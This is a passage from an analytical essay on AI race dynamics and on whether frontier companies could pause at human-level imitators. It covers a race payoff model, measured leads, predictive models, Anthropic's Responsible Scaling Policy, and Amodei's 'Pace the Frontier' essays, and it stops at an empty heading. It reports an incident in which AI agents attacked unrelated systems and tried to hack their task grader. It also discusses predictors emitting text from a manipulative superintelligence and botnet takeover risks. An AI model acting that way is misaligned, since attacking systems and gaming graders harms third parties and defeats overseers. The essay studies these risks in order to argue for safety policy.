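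Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, polls and new safety institutes. Two of the group work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Public concern is also at best indirect evidence of what a government would do in a race. The group also cites a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave disasters of this kind at least a 10% chance. If that is any guide, expert opinion falls on both sides of the 10% switching point in the table above.

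This disagreement matters because a single rival who thinks the danger is small can start a race. A side that puts the danger at 5% will build whatever the other side does. If the other side puts it at 20% and knows its rival will build, its best response is to build too (a payoff of −0.40 instead of −0.80), even though it would have kept an agreement with a rival who shared its estimate. With a dozen competitors, it is more likely than with two that at least one thinks the danger is small.

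### The case for racing, and the replies

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and then reject the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI agents at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field. The case for racing rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is possible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will be able to dominate them. The third is that a country's safety depends on who gets that power, and the fourth is that some other country is racing for it or soon will. Accepting the second and third assumptions is close to setting enmity at 1 in the race model.

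Supporters of racing also argue that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so having it early would be better. They add that AI could speed up AI research itself, which would turn a small lead into a large one, and that progress on safety may depend on having more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers.

A serious objection to stopping at imitators is that lessons from them may not carry over to their successors. If they don't, a longer pause might not make the eventual successor much safer, and a leader could give up its lead for very little gain in safety. The value of a pause depends on what researchers, including the imitators themselves, can learn without building the systems they are worried about.

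Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant the four assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake. Besides AI taking control, they list the dangers of people deliberately misusing it to dominate the world, wars to stop a rival from getting it, and cascading breakdowns as societies fail to keep up. People might also gradually hand over power because they can't compete without AI. These dangers rely on different assumptions, so doubting one danger is little reason to doubt the others. Even the country that wins the race would face most of them.

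They then question whether the winner could dominate everyone else, and whether other countries are racing at all. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also think that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, while offers to cooperate and carefully designed deterrence can make an opponent less likely to.

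Katzke and Futerman instead argue that the racers' own assumptions are reasons not to race. To give one country a decisive military advantage, a superintelligence would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so those rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Keeping it secret would be difficult, and if spies could steal the results, the lead would disappear anyway. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous. If it did stay under control, the few people directing it would have similar power over their own country, which undermines the argument that a US victory would protect democracy.

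This is a strong reply to people who expect the winner to dominate the world, but it applies less well to ordinary commercial competition. A company can train its models further with reinforcement learning to win customers, without planning to dominate anyone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count that as racing to AGI. Each improvement also brings in revenue quickly, while most of the danger may come several improvements later. Developers could therefore pass the proposed stopping point without ever facing a clear choice between stopping and building superintelligence.

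War games offer some evidence about how a race between states might go. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which describes a game where players compete to develop radically transformative AI. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, and the study suggests they would feel justified in attacking because the leader's AI could threaten their existence. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so the game is better evidence that people think of this reason for attacking than that governments would act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

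China may not be racing for AGI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies may have other aims. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If Chan is right, there is probably more room for an agreement than supporters of racing assume, but Beijing would still have to restrain companies that are already close to the frontier.

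### How far ahead the leaders are

The race model measures a lead on the same scale as safety, whereas analysts usually measure it in months. Suppose that full safety requires a pause of *T* months and that each month of waiting removes an equal share of the danger. A lead of *L* months is then worth *D* = *L*/*T*. The leader can afford full safety if *D* ≥ *e*, which means that

*T* ≤ *L*/*e*.

The longest pause a leader can sustain alone is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, meaning how much the rival minds losing compared with a disaster. If the rival minds both equally, the pause can last only as long as the lead. A less hostile rival would tolerate a longer pause.

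The top US companies have very short leads over one another. On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, with scores up to May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI was two to three months ahead. The margins of error are wider than these differences, and the top score had gone from OpenAI to Google and back between February 5 and March 5. Scores for public models can also mislead, since companies keep stronger ones unreleased for months.

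The gap between the US and China is larger. Epoch AI finds that from 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed the best US models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. More recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, but CAISI included tests that developers had not seen. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. On hacking and other cyber tasks, the gap was only four months.

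Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to change this in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. The headline went too far, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and US testing bodies, found the model significantly below the frontier on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six.

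Some reports make the gap sound smaller because they compare test scores instead of dates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), since the best US model led by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. A lead of several months can look like a few percentage points if most strong models already score near the top of a test. The gap in months is more useful for judging how long a pause could last. The gap may also be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

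*Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. At the longer-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so a four-month gap suggests that the frontier has recently been moving faster. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

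Putting these leads into the formula gives the longest pause, in months, that a leader could afford alone:

| Leader and follower | Lead | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the next company, spring 2026 (Epoch AI scores) | About 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Closed and open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| US models and China's GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
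| US and Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 7 | 14 | 35 |

Nobody has measured enmity, so these are not forecasts. It is probably lower between US companies than between the US and China, but the companies also have the shortest leads. If a ten-year pause like the one in Greenblatt's Plan A relied on a seven-month lead, it would need an enmity below about 0.06, which means a rival who hardly cared about losing. A pause of several years therefore needs the rivals to stop as well, either by agreement or because someone forces them to.

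A leader that stopped might keep its lead for longer than the table suggests, because followers learn partly from the leader. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" from stronger models. If the strongest companies stopped releasing better models, followers would have nothing new to copy and might slow down as they caught up. But they would still have their own researchers, and they could also put the imitators to work.

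## What the imitators themselves do to the length of a pause

People can do AI research, so a human-level imitator could do it too. Keeping imitators in use during a pause therefore also keeps a large supply of potential AI researchers. They could help a rival build stronger AI or help cautious people prepare for it.

Imitators shorten the pause when a rival uses them for *capabilities research* (work on making AI more capable). Suppose a leader stops with a lead of seven months, the average US lead over China since 2023. If imitators double the speed of the rival's research, the rival catches up in three and a half months. In general, if imitators multiply that speed by *k*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*k* months.

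Imitators could also speed up safety research, by a factor *m*. Let *S* be the number of years people would need, without imitators, to learn how to build a successor safely, and let *W* be the number of years a rival would need to build one anyway. The safety work finishes first if

*S*/*m* < *W*/*k*, which is the same as *m*/*k* > *S*/*W*.

Imitators that speed up both kinds of research equally don't change which finishes first, but they shrink the margin. If *S* is 5 and *W* is 6, the safety work finishes a year before the rival. If imitators triple the speed of both, it finishes after 20 months, only four months before the rival. The rival then finishes in two years instead of six, which is a problem for anything imitators can't speed up. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would be ready in time without imitators but a year late with them.

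Those who keep to the pause do no capabilities research, so *k* matters only for cheats and for countries that never joined. Imitators therefore help most when restraint is already working.

### Predictors in careless hands

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might safely use AI that only makes predictions. A user gives the model some text, and the model predicts what would come next in a world where that text existed. For example, the user could describe the start of a research project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the model would have to work out what the researchers did during that year.

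Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor could be more powerful than an imitator, because it could also predict people it has never seen, such as researchers working in better conditions. Its output would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

They expect capabilities researchers to use predictors as naturally as safety researchers would. Developers might not need new research to build AGI. A predictor can forecast what the world will look like after some action, and whether a person would approve of it. A developer could then train a model to choose actions that lead to approved futures. This would be dangerous because an action that makes the world look good on camera may not make it good. A careless developer could ignore the problem.

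For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues think powerful predictors would probably bring AGI much closer. They write that by the time a predictor could supply a complete solution to AI safety, the time left would be "minimal", though they don't give a number of months. Human-level imitators would probably arrive before such a predictor, when there was more time left, but they would also be less help to both safety research and AGI development.

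Hubinger and colleagues' point about careless users applies more directly to imitators. They think it should be quite easy to get other developers to build predictors, since few would spend heavily on an unproven method when the leader had already shown that predictors work. But the leader's example does much less to encourage careful use, because trying a different prompt costs far less than training a new model. One team might use its predictor cautiously for safety research while another, with an equally good model, asks it for something dangerous.

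This could also happen within a single careful team. Someone might ask the model about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire. If the model assigns some probability to a hostile superintelligence existing by then, it may predict what that superintelligence would write, and the user would be reading text designed to manipulate them. An imitator that copies only recorded human behavior should be less at risk of this. However, someone who could never afford a large training run could still ask such an imitator to do AI research.

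Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the leading developers would have to use predictors quickly and safely to achieve something transformative, such as a major advance in safety or coordination. The developers would also need tight control over their own staff, including filters that block unsafe prompts and careful planning of tests and releases. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the whole approach, but they are optimistic that safe strategies exist.

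### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. It says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some outside experts saw signs that full automation was on its way, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing research software.

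OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". It can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as those counts. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that, at the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

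A November update reported that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving *inference* (running a finished model) (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, or nearly $6 million over a working year of 250 days. If human-level imitators cost anything like that to run, a small group with a copy of one would gain much less than a large company.

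Speeding up one part of research can have a small effect on the whole. Suppose a project consists of 40% coding, 30% deciding what to try and what the results mean, and 30% waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6. A human-level imitator could also do the deciding, and if that became ten times faster too, the speed-up would be 2.7. Waiting would then take up most of the remaining time, and even infinitely fast imitators couldn't get the speed-up above 3.3 without more chips or better-chosen experiments.

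Google DeepMind's account of its own work fits this arithmetic. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this help includes designing models, adjusting their settings, generating training data and finding bugs. The company released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

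The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but both may be partly right. AI could have become much more useful between the report and the interview. It could also have been a major factor without visibly accelerating progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Both accounts come from the company, which has an interest in impressing customers and in staying below its own danger thresholds. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, notes that Argon's documentation lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

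If the October report is right, models that outperform people at many tasks had not yet sped up a leading company very much. This is some evidence that human-level imitators wouldn't either. But today's models are excellent at some parts of research and need people for others, so the slow parts hold back the rest. An imitator that could do all the intellectual work of a good researcher would remove most of those delays, even if today's models were better at some of that work. Its effect could therefore be larger or smaller than current evidence suggests.

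We have much less evidence on the ratio *m*/*k*, which is how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect real automation and may miss this comparison. It proposes measures to track the comparison and whether people's ability to oversee research keeps up.

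One test of models' judgment about safety research gave discouraging results. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments, then asked experienced researchers which proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, where guessing would give 50%.

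This test covers only safety research, so its scores don't give a value for *m*/*k*. Experts can also be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee a right answer. But the low scores are still a reason for concern. Capabilities researchers can often measure whether an idea worked, and developers can use RL to train models to improve those measurements. Much of safety research depends on judgments that are harder to check. Imitation might help, since a good enough imitator of safety researchers would make the same choices they do, but it would also copy their mistakes.

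*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises a further doubt about relying on automated safety research. Early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and the more capable systems that might solve it are more dangerous to build. The draft also expresses doubt that early systems would be safe or controllable. Cohen and Hutter's argument, if correct, gives some reassurance on that point about pure imitators, but it doesn't make the research problem easier.

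### Why limiting training would not be enough

The same proposal contains a serious objection to keeping human-level imitators in use. It mainly limits the computing that developers may use for training, which works only while a given amount of computing produces roughly the same capability. If people use existing models to find more efficient training methods, a developer can build much stronger AI without exceeding the limit. Human research already makes training more efficient, which is why the proposal restricts that research too, but AI that could substantially automate the research would speed up these gains.

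The proposal therefore says that once such AI exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new models. Its framework covers only training, and the authors expect controls on running models to be more invasive. They want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. A plan that permits human-level imitators would begin with such AI already in use, so it would need the more invasive controls from the start.

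To enforce a training limit, an inspector has to find out whether chips are training a model or running one. To stop people from using imitators for forbidden research, someone also has to know what the imitators are working on, because the same model on the same chips could be designing a drug or a training method.

One approach would be to let people use imitators only through approved services. The operators would keep the weights secure, record requests, and refuse to help with capabilities research. They could also limit how many copies one customer runs. But users could divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking programming and mathematics tasks, and operators would have to read a great deal of private work to detect this. These controls would do nothing about imitators whose weights were already public. Open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best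 closed ones, so if a pause began after human-level imitators were in wide use, it might be too late to control the public copies.

The strictest version of this rule would also block much of the work the pause is meant to make possible. Safety research involves many of the same tasks as capabilities research, such as training models, modifying them and studying how training changes them. If imitators refuse all AI research, they are less likely to shorten the pause, but *m* falls back towards 1. If they may help with safety research, someone has to decide which projects count as safety research. A reasonable compromise might be to let only a few supervised research groups use imitators for AI research, although every country in the agreement would want to know what the others' groups were doing.

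### Using imitators to gain time

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest ways to use predictors to make others slow down. These uses are attractive because careful developers face a trade-off. If they do too little, somebody else may cause a catastrophe first. If they ask a predictor for too much, such as a complete plan for preventing catastrophe, the request describes such an unlikely world that the predictor may treat a hostile AI as the probable author of the answer. Each extra month that others hold back reduces the pressure to make risky requests.

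The simplest use of a predictor is to warn people about a powerful system before a company releases it. They could ask the predictor what the world will look like after the release. Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't trust a prediction that everything will look wonderful, because a hostile system might have arranged for it to look that way. They think people probably could trust a prediction of ruin. Such a prediction might convince the system's creators not to release it, although this check would miss any system clever enough to hide the damage from every camera.

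A human-level imitator would be much less useful for warning developers of catastrophe. If it copies human forecasters, its forecast is roughly as good as theirs, and a developer who ignores the many warnings human experts have already given probably won't listen to a copy. The warning would be more convincing if the model had an excellent record of prediction, but then it might count as a successor under a rule based on capability.

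Hubinger and colleagues also suggest using a predictive model to find which of many arguments would best persuade others to slow capabilities research, delay a release, work on safety or work together in a single organization. They would limit this to effects over a few days or perhaps a week, because longer predictions are more likely to involve a hostile AI. They still call it quite risky.

They add that persuasion could backfire if the model produces convincing arguments for false statements, so people should make sure a statement is true before using a model to promote it. This condition is hard to meet for a pause, because experts disagree about the claims that matter most, such as how dangerous a successor would be. If people later discovered that a government had used AI to exaggerate the danger, they might stop trusting accurate warnings too.

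Companies that want to keep building could also use equally persuasive models to lobby against a pause. Imitators would help the side that favors restraint only if it had better models, used them more or had stronger arguments to begin with.

Policy analysis seems a more promising use of human-level imitators. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even fairly weak models could help people evaluate AI policies, work out how best to delay AGI and find ways to get the policies adopted. Imitators of experienced lawyers and officials could draft versions of an agreement and look for loopholes in each. This work doesn't require superhuman foresight, and people can check the results before acting on them. But faster drafting does little if governments don't want an agreement or can't agree on what each should give up.

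Hubinger and colleagues warn that if people start doing strange things because a predictive model recommended them, the model may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI already influencing the world. It then becomes more likely to predict text written by that AI. They therefore recommend taking a few reasonable actions with broad effects rather than many odd, narrow ones. The concern applies mainly to models that infer the state of the world, and less to simple copies of human behavior.

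Finally, predictors could earn money by forecasting technological developments outside AI. Their owners could use the profits to fund safety research or to "buy off or redirect capabilities researchers". The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year to do something else would cost $10 billion a year, which is expensive but not impossible for a large company or government.

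Buying off a rival's researchers slows the rival only while human researchers are scarce. If the rival can run imitators that do the same research, it can replace the people it loses, and the payments gain very little time. The money might do more good if it went to the rival itself as compensation for holding back.

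## Pauses by companies, alone and together

A few companies train the strongest AI models, and any of them could cancel its next training run without a law or treaty. In a *unilateral pause*, one company stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a *conditional pause*, a company stops for as long as others follow, or promises to stop once they agree to. In a *coordinated pause*, several companies stop together under a shared rule. A *pact* is an agreement for a coordinated pause that companies make among themselves, without governments.

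| | Unilateral pause | Conditional pause | Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | One company stops building successors | One company stops, or offers to, and its rivals respond | Every company near the frontier stops |
| How others would know | The company lets outsiders check | The company lets outsiders check, and also needs evidence about its rivals | Inspectors work inside every member company |
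| What ends it | The company changes its mind or runs out of lead | The company decides that its rivals aren't following | A member cheats, an outsider catches up or a court forbids it |

Outsiders can't tell from product releases whether a company has paused, because companies keep finished models unreleased for months. A company with no new products may still be training stronger models, and one that releases a product may have trained the model before it paused.

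The condition in a conditional pause can make a large difference to whether stopping is worth the risk. Take the earlier example of two rivals who both put the danger of catastrophe at 20%. Mutual restraint is worth 0.50 to each, a mutual race −0.40, and holding back alone −0.80. Suppose one of them pauses first. With probability *q* the other follows, and otherwise the first company resumes, having lost a fraction *f* of what holding back throughout would have cost it. If the rival would have raced against a company that never paused, pausing is the better choice when

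0.50*q* − (1 − *q*)(0.40 + 0.40*f*) > −0.40, which simplifies to *q* > 0.4*f*/(0.9 + 0.4*f*).

A company that never resumes (*f* = 1) needs at least a 31% chance that its rival will follow. If the loss from a failed attempt is only a quarter as large, a 10% chance is enough.

A rival who puts the danger at 5% is harder to deal with, because it prefers to build even if the other company has stopped for good (a value of 0.75 instead of 0.50). But if the other company will resume as soon as it notices, cheating leads to a mutual race, which the rival values at only 0.28. The rival then gains from cheating only if it can build alone for about 47% of the race before anyone finds out. So a conditional pause can restrain a rival that would cheat on an unconditional one, provided somebody detects the cheating early enough. The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that a company can tell whether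 its rival has also paused.

### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

The best-documented promise of a unilateral pause is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", defining the second and third in detail and leaving the fourth and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later.

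Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If its models had improved faster than its safeguards, it would have had to stop until the safeguards caught up, even if its rivals carried on.

Some of this worked. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it wrote that the rules had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous content, and that it had introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

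The capability thresholds worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A pause that depends on a capability threshold would face the same problem. The company would have to decide whether to give up revenue based on evidence that its own experts dispute.

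The higher levels also required safeguards that one company might be unable to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that took its promise literally could have had to pause for years.

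Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's promise to meet an absolute standard of safety regardless of what others did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

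This reasoning fits the race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared hadn't arisen yet. It changed the policy before the promise became hard to keep, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it. The commitment lasted 29 months. Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy, so no outsider could have held the company to the original terms.

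### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to version 3.0 replaces the old commitment with promises that depend on competitors. Some of them apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields. For now, Anthropic applies this definition only to AI research, testing whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

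| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
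| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it describes the most likely case. The conditions for these pauses may seldom be met, because the top US companies are usually only a few months apart and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones. Clear evidence that no competitor is close would also be hard to get while companies keep their best models private.

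A human-level imitator that could do all of a good researcher's work might well count as highly capable. If Anthropic were far ahead, it would then have to justify the imitator's safety before going further, which is roughly where a pause at imitators would begin. But Anthropic would no longer have to wait once it lost its lead, even if no one had learned how to build a successor safely.

Version 3.0 does make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it judges that the industry's AI poses a high absolute risk, and justifies continuing partly by citing the risks that others create anyway, it must explain how its models compare with theirs and what it has done to raise awareness. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps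 govern the company. The public could therefore find out that Anthropic was continuing despite serious danger, but disclosure alone would not stop it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar escape clauses in their rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A single developer without comparable safeguards could therefore lead all three companies to loosen their rules.

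### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a way to stop together. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted developers to set up a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The company repeated its warning that slowing down alone could backfire. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

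In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

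The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder versions of the incident have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
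2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step matters for all the pauses in this section. If evaluators worked inside several companies, each company would have better evidence of what the others were doing, so it could more easily act on a conditional promise. Evaluators would need to see unfinished training runs as well as finished models, and Amodei's plan includes this access.

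But Amodei proposes slowing development, which he calls pacing, rather than pausing it. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them for safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to learn from, which partly answers the worry that a pause might teach people nothing about successors. But it also complicates going back to pure imitators, because many of the failures that researchers want to study seem to come from RL. They would have to keep some RL-trained models for research even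 if nobody else could use them.

The industry's first reactions to the essay were favorable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, a personal newsletter, adds the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

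Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader, even if the person proposing it is sincere. Rivals have the same reason to be suspicious, and any pact would have to address that suspicion.

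President Trump met technology leaders at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

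The accord gave some support to the first step of Amodei's plan, and he later credited it with encouraging measures like embedded evaluators. It did much less for the second step. Companies that wanted to limit their speed together needed the government's backing, and the president had told them to keep going.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic then backed its words with a small sacrifice. At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel to his essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its main announcement. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people want) and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.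 He said that no incident had prompted it. Roger Dearnaley, replying to the post, added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

A six-week delay would use up roughly 70% of a two-month lead, so it is a real sacrifice for a company with close rivals. It is only a fifth of the average US lead over China, which is seven months.

However, the delay covers pretraining, which a pause at human-level imitators would allow, but not RL, which such a pause would mostly forbid. OpenAI reportedly got 18 months of gains from one base model, which shows how much a company can improve its models without new pretraining. Unless Anthropic also slows its RL, its existing models can keep improving during the six weeks.

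Two of the unreleased Anthropic models that 机器之心 described date from September and November, so the company was still training stronger systems while Amodei was arguing for a slower pace. His definition of pacing allows such training.

The other companies that welcomed his plan did not slow down either. Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 models that autumn, and OpenAI announced its automated research intern even as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown.

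Training runs take months to plan, so releases in October don't prove that a company ignored an essay from September. Most of these companies had also agreed only to the idea of slowing down together. They could support a pact and race until they had one without contradicting themselves, as the race model predicts.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are large, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. The speed limit comes closest to a restraint on successors,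 because it would apply to what automated researchers may do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He proposes a conditional national pause that would begin before any agreement. The US would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

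### Should one company stop first?

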